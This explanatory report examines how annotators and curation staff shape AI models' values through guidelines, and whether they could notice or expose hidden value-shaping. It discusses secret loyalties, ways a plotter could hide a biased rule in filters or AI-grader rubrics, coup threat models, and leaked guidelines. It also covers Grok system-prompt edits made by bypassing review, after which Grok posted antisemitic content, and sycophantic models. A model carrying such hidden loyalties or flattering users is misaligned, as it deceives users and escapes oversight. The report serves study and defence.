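# How data annotators and curation staff could notice and resist value-shaping instructions

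## How human data work shapes a model's values

Data annotators write, label, compare or grade the material that companies use to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some companies call them tutors, raters or data workers. Curation staff select, filter, weight or rewrite training data, or manage the people who do. Both groups affect what a chatbot such as ChatGPT can do, as well as its manners and values, including which requests it refuses, how readily it flatters users and which political questions it treats as open.

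Data workers shape a model's values mostly by following written guidelines. An annotator comparing two answers about a tax usually relies on the guidelines to decide which is better. Hundreds or thousands of other people may be applying the same page, so a change to it can change how the model answers everyone. Companies use this power mainly to make their models useful and inoffensive. Someone could also use it to make a model quietly favour a person, a company, a party or a government, and the workers who apply the guidelines would be among the few people in a position to notice. Whether they would notice, and what they could do about it, depends a good deal on how their work is set up.

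### The stages of the work

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in stages. First the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it copied from the web. *Humans in the AI loop*, a guide to data work by the campaign group Privacy International, describes this material as "unlabeled yet curated". Curation staff pick the sources, remove spam and duplicates, and decide how much weight to give the rest, but nobody labels each passage as good or bad. Usually an engineer writes a filter, or trains a small classifier to recognise unwanted pages, and runs it over the whole collection, so one line in a filter can affect the model more than months of one person's labelling.

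After this stage, a model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. People teach it to do so by writing examples, each pairing a question a user might ask with the answer the model should give. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows an out-of-work writer under the pseudonym Katya. She took a job with Mercor, a vendor (a company that recruits and manages annotators for AI developers). There she joined several hundred people who wrote likely questions, then ideal answers, then long checklists of what made each answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

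Judging answers is quicker than writing them. In a preference comparison, the model produces two answers to the same question and the annotator marks the better one, which trains the model to produce more answers like it. Katya's second job was similar. She graded real conversations on how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. There is no neutral answer to what tone suits a stranger practising English, so either the guideline's writers or the annotator has to decide.

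The checklists from Katya's first job are rubrics, which are lists of criteria, usually with points, that a person or an AI uses to grade an answer. Models improved fast at programming because they could practise against an automatic check of whether their code ran. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars, according to 凤凰网, to write down what good work looks like. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens the job to designing the bar exam for lawyers, an apt comparison because whoever sets an exam also decides what candidates will bother to learn.

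Once a rubric exists, a second model can score each answer against it, a method called AI feedback. The model can also score answers against a behaviour document, which is a developer's statement of how its model should act (Anthropic calls its version a constitution). People still write and revise the document, read samples of the grading and correct mistakes. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German government's development agency, similarly finds that developers still need people to validate and refine machine-written training data. But people do a smaller share of the grading, and one sentence in a rubric can determine millions of grades that no annotator sees.

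### Who does it, and how many

The developer's own employees usually write the behaviour documents, design the filters for the first stage and decide which data to commission. According to GIZ, some technology companies also keep small in-house annotation teams for sensitive tasks. These companies send most large-scale annotation elsewhere because staff at headquarters cost more.

Data work done elsewhere goes through vendors, whose permanent employees recruit people, deal with the client and audit quality. At outsourcing firms such as Sama in Kenya, the annotators are also employees, mostly on short contracts, and work in an office under team leaders. On platforms such as Appen or Scale AI's Remotasks, they are freelancers who take tasks as they become available. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a newer tier of freelancers at Mercor, Surge AI and similar firms: programmers,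 lawyers, bankers and journalists, some paid $150 an hour or more. Most data workers earn far less. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union survey of 160 people in the United States, found median pay of $15 an hour, and GIZ cites under $2 an hour for Kenyans who helped develop ChatGPT.

Nobody has a good count of the whole workforce. GIZ refers to millions worldwide, but that includes people who moderate social media or outline objects in pictures for self-driving cars. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimated that the US industry supported nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" in 2024, plus 9,000 full-time jobs. Scale AI commissioned that estimate, and Combs (2025) pointed out in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says* that the industry had a large stake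 at the time in a possible rule change that would make contract workers easier to use.

Figures for single companies are firmer, though they come from the companies themselves. Scale AI claims a pool of more than 700,000 graduates. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* cites two people who worked on a Mercor project for Meta and said it had over 5,000 workers at its peak. Mercor called the information inaccurate but would not say which part. None of these figures separates work that bears on a chatbot's values from other work, or the people who write guidelines from those who follow them.

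### How a guideline becomes a disposition

Suppose a developer has collected a large set of preference comparisons. It uses them to fit a reward model, a second AI model that reads an answer and gives it a single number, r. The standard formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. It gives a probability of one half when the scores are equal, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities match the annotators' choices.

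For example, annotators might compare two answers to questions about a disputed tax. Answer A sets out the arguments without picking a side, and answer B recommends one. The guideline doesn't say whether answers should take sides, annotators choose A half the time, and the fitted gap, rA − rB, is 0. The developer then adds a line telling annotators to prefer answers that do not take sides on disputed policy. A now wins 80% of the time, even though some annotators forget the line and others disagree about what counts as disputed. Putting 0.8 into the formula gives exp(−(rA − rB)) = 0.25, so the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

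The reward model scores any text by its features, so whatever the A answers had in common will tend to score higher on housing or immigration as well as on tax. The developer next trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the known solution to this optimization problem: the new probability of an answer is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the old model gave A-like and B-like answers equally often and β is 1, the new model gives A-like answers 80% of the time, the same rate at which the annotators chose them. If β is 0.5, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the model gives A-like answers 94% of the time.

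Experiments have also found this kind of exaggeration, including in training on written answers, which has no β. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 200 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans in the United States had different majority answers. They reworded half of the questions 25 ways each and built eleven training sets, in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three models on these sets by several methods. On the questions used in training, the models leaned an average of about 12 percentage points further than their data. On the other hundred questions, they leaned the same way but less strongly. Having the models reason before answering removed much of the exaggeration but not the lean.

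The study used small models, and survey majorities in place of annotators, so the 12-point figure is not a reliable estimate for a commercial chatbot. The spread to uncovered questions matters more, because it means a guideline about some topics can shift a model's answers on others.

Liu and colleagues found that a second round of training on balanced written answers brought a slanted model back to the middle, while balanced preference comparisons mostly left it about as slanted as before. They also had slanted models answer ordinary test questions, including school arithmetic problems, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the political lean, though a person checking the arithmetic would have had little reason to object.

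Teaching a model a new trait does not take much data. Bhalla and colleagues altered the examples for 5% of the prompts at each of two training stages to teach a model an arbitrary trait, such as formality, overconfidence or a habit of bringing up goblins. The training worked for every trait, and the model taught to bring up goblins did so in half of its answers on one set of test questions.

They also measured how the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones in Dolci, a widely used public set of preference data. Those differences predicted how training would change the model's behaviour with an R² of 0.9 (1 is perfect), although predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 0.58. Among other things, the data rewarded going along with unsafe requests, and the model became less safe, which presumably nobody had asked for. Training reinforces whatever separates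 the chosen answers from the rejected ones, whether or not anybody wrote it down, so anyone who finds a slant in a model can't assume it was deliberate.

### Ordinary guidance and misuse

A value-shaping instruction is any instruction about training data that changes what a model favours, avoids or treats as contested. Examples include the rule about disputed policy, "prefer the politer answer", "do not explain how to make a nerve agent" and "mark down answers that lecture the user".

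Every guideline contains some value-shaping instructions, because annotators need a basis for ranking one answer above another. Even "prefer the more helpful answer" requires a judgment about whether a blunt truth helps more than a kind evasion, and whether the model should help a user do something foolish. If the guideline doesn't settle these questions, annotators decide them by their own tastes, and the model learns those instead. A worker who reported every value-shaping instruction would therefore have to report every guideline.

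But the arithmetic is the same for any rule. If the line about disputed policy were replaced with "prefer the answer that speaks more warmly of the finance minister" and annotators followed it 80% of the time, the fitted gap would again be 1.39. Training would again favour warm answers in general, possibly about the minister's party and record as well. A developer could hide that line among forty sensible ones, put it in a rubric that only an AI grader reads, or skip the guideline and have an engineer filter articles critical of the minister out of the training text.

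Misuse of training is value-shaping that serves a particular actor and that its organisers either hide from people entitled to know or carry out without the required approval. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for objectives that favour an actor only when a private trigger condition is present. A model trained to favour the finance minister in every conversation would fall outside that definition, but it would fit the broader one as long as nobody had disclosed the bias.

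Misuse does not always produce a secret loyalty. For example, an employee might add an unapproved rule so clumsily that users notice the result within a day. Nor is it always misuse to train a model to favour a particular actor. A company may openly train its customer-service bot to recommend its own products, and most people would not object. The minister's rule differs from the company's in who knows about it and who agreed to it, but an annotator comparing two answers against a guideline cannot see either of these things.

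## Three views of workers as a safeguard

An annotator may not be able to see who approved a rule, but thousands of people may read it, and anyone planning to misuse training has to take all of them into account. Researchers who study how people seize power consider this very important. Researchers who study data work mostly doubt that annotators can check anyone. Others, including some people who write AI companies' rules or work on AI security, would put the check somewhere else. Few of these people were specifically considering annotators and hidden bias, so their arguments have to be extended somewhat to cover this case.

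### Workers as a check

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the general argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a workforce to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can work slowly, refuse or tell someone. According to the study, people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has always been one of the main limits on power.

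Needing other people constrains a leader even when nobody refuses. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson pointed out that leaders who want more power have to give their supporters a plausible ideology and justify each move, so they can seldom grab power openly. He also mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

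Law and military tradition also expect subordinates to use their own judgement. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) gives the example of soldiers, who should question or even override an order to harm innocent civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues on the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. They argue that it developed on the assumption that these people must still obey the law themselves. But both examples concern orders that are illegal or plainly wrong, and instructing annotators to prefer warm answers about the finance minister may well be legal.

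For AI training in particular, Forethought argued in April 2025 that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model took so much technical work that somebody would very probably notice. The study's authors expect this protection to weaken as AI systems take over the research, because a chief executive could then give the job to machines, with few people left to watch. While AI does only part of the research, many of the people still involved might blow the whistle, so a careful plotter has reason to wait. Human workers are therefore a safeguard that may not last. Annotators could lose their role before engineers do, since AI feedback has already replaced much of their grading. (Forethought would like AI systems themselves to refuse such work and raise the alarm.)

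A little arithmetic shows why numbers matter. Suppose that each of n people working on a scheme has a probability p of exposing it, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, exposure is 99% likely with 5,000 annotators, about the number who reportedly worked on Mercor's project for Meta. With 20 engineers, p would have to be about 22% to give the same result. The numbers are invented, but they show why a plotter would want to keep the group small and how a large workforce could deter misuse without anyone having to speak up.

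Annotators' chances of noticing something are not independent, because people who read the same innocuous page tend to miss the same things. If there is a 90% chance that a rule looks ordinary to every reader, the chance of exposure cannot rise above 10%, however many readers there are.

People also look to each other when deciding what to do. In the AXRP interview, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of an army can take over a country when most soldiers would rather it didn't. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and can't safely ask each other what they think, so they judge by appearances. One common tactic is to call the senior officers together, announce that they have all agreed to the coup, and count on nobody objecting. Annotators who work alone and never meet have a similar problem, because someone who finds a rule odd sees only that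 everyone else seems to be following it.

This matters more for refusing than for leaking. A refusal stops a project only if many workers join in, but one worker can send a guideline to a journalist. So the case for workers as a check is stronger when it rests on the chance of a leak than on the chance of a strike.

### Workers without the means to object

Labour researchers describe annotators as having very little room to notice or resist value-shaping instructions. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020), based on fieldwork at two annotation companies, argues that labels reflect the priorities of clients and managers far more than earlier research had assumed. That research had mostly blamed biased labels on annotators' own opinions. To explain why annotators accept the categories they are given, the paper uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of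 symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that then seem legitimate and natural. Symbolic power works when people accept someone's right to set the categories and don't notice that the categories are arbitrary. An annotator in this position doesn't weigh whether to obey a questionable rule, because the rule looks like a technical specification.

Annotators also often see clients as better informed because clients supplied the data and the labels, according to *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting crowdsourced datasets. An annotator who wonders about the rule on the finance minister may reasonably suppose that somebody higher up has a good reason for it.

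Pay has a similar effect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found that workers in insecure jobs set aside their own judgement and try to guess what the client wants, because they may not be paid if they guess wrong. Developers also commonly measure quality by how much annotators agree, so a worker who dissents looks careless.

Majority voting, the usual way of combining judgements, then removes much of the remaining dissent. Suppose one annotator in five quietly refuses to favour the minister, so 80% of individual judgements follow the rule. If the developer collects three independent judgements on each pair of answers and keeps the majority view, about 90% of the final labels follow the rule. With five judgements, about 94% do.

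Munir and colleagues also describe a shift from people producing labels to people checking a machine's suggestions. Checkers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. When a company produces millions of items this way, people can only spot-check them. The presence of humans in the process is therefore weak evidence that anyone has thought about a given label.

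Even a worker who objects may have no one to raise the objection with. *CrowdWorkSheets* notes that clients on some platforms can block workers who offer feedback, without consequences for themselves, and that anonymity and distance make it hard for annotators to organise. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) looked at employment contracts for a related job, reviewing social media posts. It argues that confidentiality agreements and visas tied to the job together keep workers quiet, and that the workers have no way to influence the policies they apply. People earning a few dollars an hour are also unlikely to have savings to live on if they lose the work.

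These researchers care mainly about fairness to workers and about minority views that disappear from datasets. They did not ask whether annotators could expose a plot, and an annotator who cannot change a rule may still be able to leak it. Much of their evidence also comes from image labelling, content moderation and crowd platforms, so it may not apply to a lawyer earning $150 an hour through Mercor, who probably has other ways to make a living.

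Poverty and secrecy make each worker less likely to speak out, but a large enough workforce could partly make up for that. Symbolic power is a bigger problem for anyone relying on the size of the workforce, because it affects all the workers at once. If the minister's rule looks natural to all 5,000 annotators, having so many of them doesn't make an objection more likely.

### A check that belongs elsewhere

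Even a well-paid annotator with nothing to fear might not have the right to overrule a guideline. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), distinguishes three roles annotators can have when a developer trains a model on their judgements. They can extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time for. They can provide evidence, for instance about whether a claim is true or whether most people would find a joke offensive. Or they can exercise authority, as a kind of small legislature that represents the public.

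Developers have often wanted annotators to apply the developers' judgement rather than their own. In 2022, OpenAI researchers training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A labour researcher would see this as filtering out dissent, while a developer would see it as ordinary quality control, since annotators who each apply their own values produce inconsistent training data.

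Coyne gives two reasons why developers may be entitled to work this way. A company's reputation depends on how its product talks to people, and the company may even have a free speech interest in it. The arrangement also keeps responsibility in one place. If annotators really decided how a model behaves, it would be less clear who should answer for the harm it did. Or a company could keep control and avoid blame by claiming that the annotators had decided.

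Annotators have a much weaker claim to decide. On Coyne's account, the job of annotator doesn't by itself give anyone authority over a model. To have that authority, annotators would need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would probably have to agree to be bound by their decisions. Vendors recruit people for their skills and availability, so their workforces rarely meet either condition.

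But Coyne limits developers' authority. He would let them choose whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, but he thinks they should seek binding input from the wider community on political controversies, such as whether it should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. The case for the developer's authority is therefore weakest on the subjects where a hidden bias would do the most damage, though this doesn't give individual annotators the right to decide instead.

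Someone has to make these choices, though, and a developer can make them openly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that making a model more intelligent won't determine which trade-offs it should make between values, so people need to write down what they want and let others argue with it. With a public behaviour document, users can tell whether a model's odd answer is a fault or intended, and the company has to make changes explicitly. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the document or propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version.

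This gives employees a proper way to object before a rule reaches annotators, although the invitation presumably doesn't extend to contractors at vendors. OpenAI says the document leaves out some internal policy distinctions and much of how training works, so a biased line in a guideline might never appear in the public version.

A workforce that feels free to override its instructions would also be a danger. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from secret changes, counts insiders among the main threats, including people with strong ideologies, personal grievances or ties to foreign intelligence. A policy of letting annotators follow their consciences would cover those people too. It is hard to see how a vendor could encourage workers to object to a pro-government rule on grounds of conscience without also encouraging others to object to a fair one.

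A company also wouldn't need annotators to find a broad political bias. Banerjee and Aarne consider it fairly easy to detect, because evaluators can repeatedly ask the finished model about sensitive topics, though they admit that people will disagree about what counts as neutral. Testing also can't show where a slant came from. Since training can produce slants that nobody intended, a guideline that prescribes one may be much better evidence of misuse than any number of the model's answers.

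A serious plotter would probably avoid annotators. Judging enough answers to shape a model would be too much work for the plotter and a few trusted allies. Corrupting the people who normally do the judging would mean approaching a lot of strangers, many of them anonymous, and would probably leave a paper trail. On this argument, human feedback is an unlikely route for misuse, so a safeguard made of annotators would protect against something few plotters would try.

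That argument is convincing for an outsider or a lone employee, but less so for a chief executive, who doesn't need to corrupt anyone because annotators can follow a biased guideline without knowing what it is for. The work may also take less labour than it sounds, since Bhalla and colleagues taught models new traits by altering the examples for only 5% of prompts. The paper trail is a more serious obstacle, but only if someone who reads it understands it and passes it on. Annotators also do some good if plotters avoid using them because there would be too many potential witnesses.

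The alternative is to build checks into the development process. Forethought sees the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger and recommends having different teams control different stages of the work, several people review all the code, and independent auditors examine the training data and the inside of the model. Leaders can weaken these checks too. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers in case other ways of keeping a project transparent fail. Even a system built around audits may therefore depend on someone speaking up, although that person is more likely to be an engineer, an auditor or a member of the curation staff than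 an annotator.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about p, which in the earlier arithmetic is the chance that any one worker exposes the misuse. That chance depends largely on the answers to five questions.

1. Do the instructions reach workers at all? The many-hands argument needs them to. A plotter who can use a data filter or a rubric for an AI grader may never have to show an annotator anything, although some engineers or curation staff might still see it.

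2. How much can one worker see? An annotator may have the biased line but not know who the client is, who approved the rule or what the rest of the training data looks like.

3. Could a worker tell misuse from ordinary guidance? Banerjee and Aarne observe that human organisations already blur the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. If executives and scholars can't agree where it lies, an annotator with a few minutes per task will struggle to find it.

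4. Would people who recognised misuse go along with it anyway? Forethought relies on their reluctance, while labour researchers point to everything that makes reluctance expensive. Research on obedience, and on officials who took part in wrongdoing, bears on both claims.

5. Can workers object or report safely, and does anything change when they do? The answer depends on how companies have treated annotators who complained, what has happened to whistleblowers in other industries, and whether the law protects a contractor who works for a vendor in one country and, indirectly, for a developer in another.

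## Which value-shaping instructions pass through workers' hands

Guidelines are usually confidential, so outsiders know them mostly from leaks and files accidentally left unsecured. Since early 2025, journalists have seen guidelines for people working on models from xAI, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some gave workers openly political instructions. Over the same period, though, xAI changed its chatbot's politics several times without needing annotators.

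### Political guidelines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, calls its annotators tutors and trains them to work on a chatbot named Grok. In February 2025 Business Insider described the training documents, after speaking to seven current and former employees. According to five workers, every new tutor had to read one that set out ten principles for Grok. Most of these would suit any chatbot: be unbiased, be witty at appropriate moments, don't preach. Only one mentioned the company's owner. It was "Do not impersonate Elon Musk (unless prompted to)", which hardly amounts to a request for favourable treatment.

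The instructions on politics required tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers, on the grounds that wokeness had become "a breeding ground for bias". Grok was supposed to avoid the topics of racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, which the document listed as "social phobias", unless a user raised them. The document also discouraged "activism" about politics and the climate.

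xAI showed tutors how to apply all this with sample answers, each graded as a "shining example" or as a breach of the company's principles. In one, a user asked whether it was possible to be racist against white people. Grok said yes, then added a paragraph on how racism is often systemic and may affect marginalized groups differently. xAI counted that as a violation because the added paragraph undermined what should have been "a hard yes". It also marked down a list of steps the US government was taking at the border, because the list left out the government's critics. But it approved of an answer that called the "one-drop rule", under which a single African ancestor made someone black, antiquated and overly simplistic. Tutors therefore had to learn the company's preferences from examples, much as annotators do elsewhere, because the more right-wing answer wasn't always the approved one.

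Late in 2024 xAI also started a project on "political neutrality", according to two people who knew about it. Workers wrote questions to challenge Grok on feminism, socialism and gender identity, then adjusted its answers. They trained it to be more open to ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories and to watch for political correctness, such as using the term LGBTQ+ unprompted. On a separate project, tutors chose the best AI-generated pictures for each prompt from sets of eight. Many of the hundreds of pictures they reviewed showed Donald Trump, Kamala Harris or Musk, and tutors understood that the selection reflected what users of X, Musk's social network, had requested.

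xAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment. Four workers thought the training favoured the right, though another called it "very normal work". The general direction was no secret, since Musk had promised in public that Grok would put truth ahead of "political correctness". The leak mainly added the detail of how tutors were to get it there.

Apple's case was subtler, because it involved changes between two versions of a guideline. In September 2025 Politico compared the instructions annotators had used from 2024 to early 2025 with a set Apple issued in March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration. About 200 people in Barcelona used these instructions in their work for TransPerfect, a translation and data company. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarizes the main findings. Apple had removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism";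 Apfelpatient, a German site about Apple, reports that more general language on discrimination replaced "systemic racism". Apple had also added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to its list of sensitive topics, which already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. The new version went into more detail about Trump, but Politico found no change in how the model should ultimately behave towards him.

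Under a new category, "Apple Brand Impacts", annotators had to treat prompts about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive, according to Particle News' *Apple disputes report of AI guideline changes tied to Trump's return*. Of all the leaked rules for annotators, this one comes closest to serving the developer. But calling a topic sensitive doesn't determine which answer annotators should prefer. On a question about working conditions in Apple's supply chain, for example, extra care might mean checking the facts twice or preferring the milder answer. An annotator would need the rest of the guideline, and probably some rated examples, to know which.

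Both companies denied the story. Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false" and said that it updated its topics regularly. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, said that the company had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. As 9to5Mac pointed out, Apple did not deny the specific edits. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* took Apple's side but also noted that the denials were about "policy". The leak and the denials could both be true, because a company can change much of its wording and sincerely believe its policy is the same. The updates averaged more than one a week, so the March edits would have arrived as part of a steady stream.

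### Guidelines about safety and manners

Most of the other leaked material has little to do with parties or politicians. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (July 2025) described 83 pages of safety rules that the vendor Surge AI had left in a Google document open to anyone with the link. Surge hires its annotators through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech. According to the document's introduction, most of the latest changes allowed chatbots to do more, and annotators who kept marking acceptable answers as unsafe were probably "misreading the rules or overthinking it".

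Under the rules, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing an agenda but could tell an inoffensive joke about gay people. It should not explain how to break into an office building, but it could describe in general terms how people do. Medical advice was "always prohibited". Annotators also had to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Many AI researchers would dispute that judgement, but a worker could easily have applied it without questioning it.

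Surge replied that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". It had last updated the document on 16 July 2024, a year before the report, which fits poorly with the claim about its age. Inc. described the document as guidance given to contract workers but did not tie the rules to a particular model, so it is hard to tell which chatbot, if any, was trained using them.

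A second file from Surge listed websites that workers could and could not use while improving Anthropic's model, Claude. Approved sites included the Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the investment research firm Morningstar. According to Business Insider's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, Anthropic said that it had not known the list existed and that the vendor had made it without Anthropic's involvement. A list of trusted sources can affect a model's opinions as much as a rule about tone. If Anthropic's account is right, the vendor's workers were following a value-shaping instruction that the developer had neither written nor seen.

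Scale AI, one of Surge's main competitors, was careless in a more alarming way. Business Insider found 85 of its documents, totaling thousands of pages, open to anyone with the link. They included at least seven confidential manuals for work on Google's chatbot Bard and material on at least ten projects for xAI. Some files were also editable, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. No tampering has been reported, but a stranger with the link could apparently have added a line to a live guideline, and annotators would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

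The leak about OpenAI's Project Lily is the most recent of these and gives the best picture of current work at a leading developer. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published in the technology magazine 404 Media in September, drew on instruction guides, internal chat channels and the rating system itself. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, then rate and criticize several possible replies. According to one guide, an excellent reply is helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". The contractors also train ChatGPT not to talk about itself as if it were human, and to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter and agree with users. Sycophancy had become a serious problem for OpenAI, and several lawsuits allege that this trait in an earlier model contributed to users' suicides.

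OpenAI told Cox that it filters conversations to remove personal information before contractors see them, and acknowledged that the filter makes mistakes. The report was mainly about privacy, and nothing in it suggests that the instructions served a hidden purpose. But it shows that in late 2026 one of the largest developers was still using people to adjust something as basic as how warmly its chatbot treats a user. Someone who wanted the model to speak more warmly about a particular politician could, in principle, use the same process.

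These leaks are weaker evidence that workers can act as a check than they might appear. The Surge and Scale AI files became public because the companies had left them open, so no worker had to take a risk. The reports on xAI and Project Lily did depend on people willing to talk to journalists, and xAI gave its rules to every new tutor.

Some companies publish at least part of their rules. OpenAI released guidelines for ChatGPT in February 2023. According to *'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023), they said that on touchy subjects such as racism, the chatbot should present other people's viewpoints and not judge one group as good or bad. When a rule is public, annotators can at least check an instruction that looks leaked against it.

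### Instructions required by a government

In China the state openly sets some of the rules. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, deals mainly with AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. It lists 31 kinds of risk. The first group covers breaches of the "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the national image and threats to national unity. The list also covers more familiar subjects such as discrimination, defamation and privacy.

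Companies must train annotators in the relevant laws and the annotation rules, then test them. Only people who pass may do the work, and they must retake the training and test periodically. The company must be able to suspend or remove them. The person who labels an item may not also review it. Companies must write separate rules for "functional" annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, and "safety" annotation, which should cover all 31 risks. At least one reviewer must approve every piece of safety data, but companies only need to check samples from each batch of functional data.

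Companies should keep at least 500 test questions that a model must refuse and another 500 that it must answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't simply refuse to discuss politics. Somebody, or another model, has to produce acceptable answers for it to learn from.

A companion standard covers only annotation. Its public draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), splits the work among annotators, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who make spot checks. Safety data should make up at least 30% of the annotated examples used for fine-tuning. If more than 5% of a batch of safety data breaks the rules, the company must discard the whole batch. Every correction leaves a record of who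 made the original label, who changed it and when. The draft explains how to settle disputes about labels but gives workers no procedure for disputing a rule.

The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), took effect at the same time as the broader standard and has a similar structure. It is a recommended standard, and its full text was not freely available when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the draft in October 2025. Some of the draft's figures may have changed. The centre also doubted how far the authorities could enforce the stricter parts of the broader standard on companies competing so fiercely.

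China's approach suggests that a plotter would not always want to keep annotators in the dark. A government that can make its preferences official has no need to hide them, and a large workforce becomes an asset. Examinations and reviewers make the labels more consistent, and correction records make it easy to find anyone who quietly departs from the rules. Annotators' main threat is exposure, which does the government little harm because the standard is already public.

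### Changes that no annotator sees

The quickest way to change a chatbot's answers is to edit its system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation. This leaves the model itself unchanged, so it isn't strictly training, but users may notice little difference. Three examples from 2025 involve xAI's Grok.

In February, somebody added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved. X users found the instruction because xAI let them read the system prompt, and the company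 removed it after they pointed it out. So a single employee was able to make the chatbot protect its owner until users, rather than colleagues, intervened.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that this person had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised extra checks, a team to monitor Grok around the clock and publication of its system prompts on GitHub. It never disclosed who had made the change, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter noted in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing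 white genocide into conversations*. The edit was clumsy enough to be obvious. An instruction that affected only relevant questions, and only slightly, might have lasted much longer.

By July xAI itself was making the changes. WBUR (2025) reported that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the Fourth of July weekend xAI added a public instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI apologized and said that outdated code upstream of the chatbot, active for 16 hours, had left Grok open to influence from extremist posts on X. Its statement, preserved on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*,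 adds that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If old code can add instructions, a prompt published on GitHub may not be everything the model receives.

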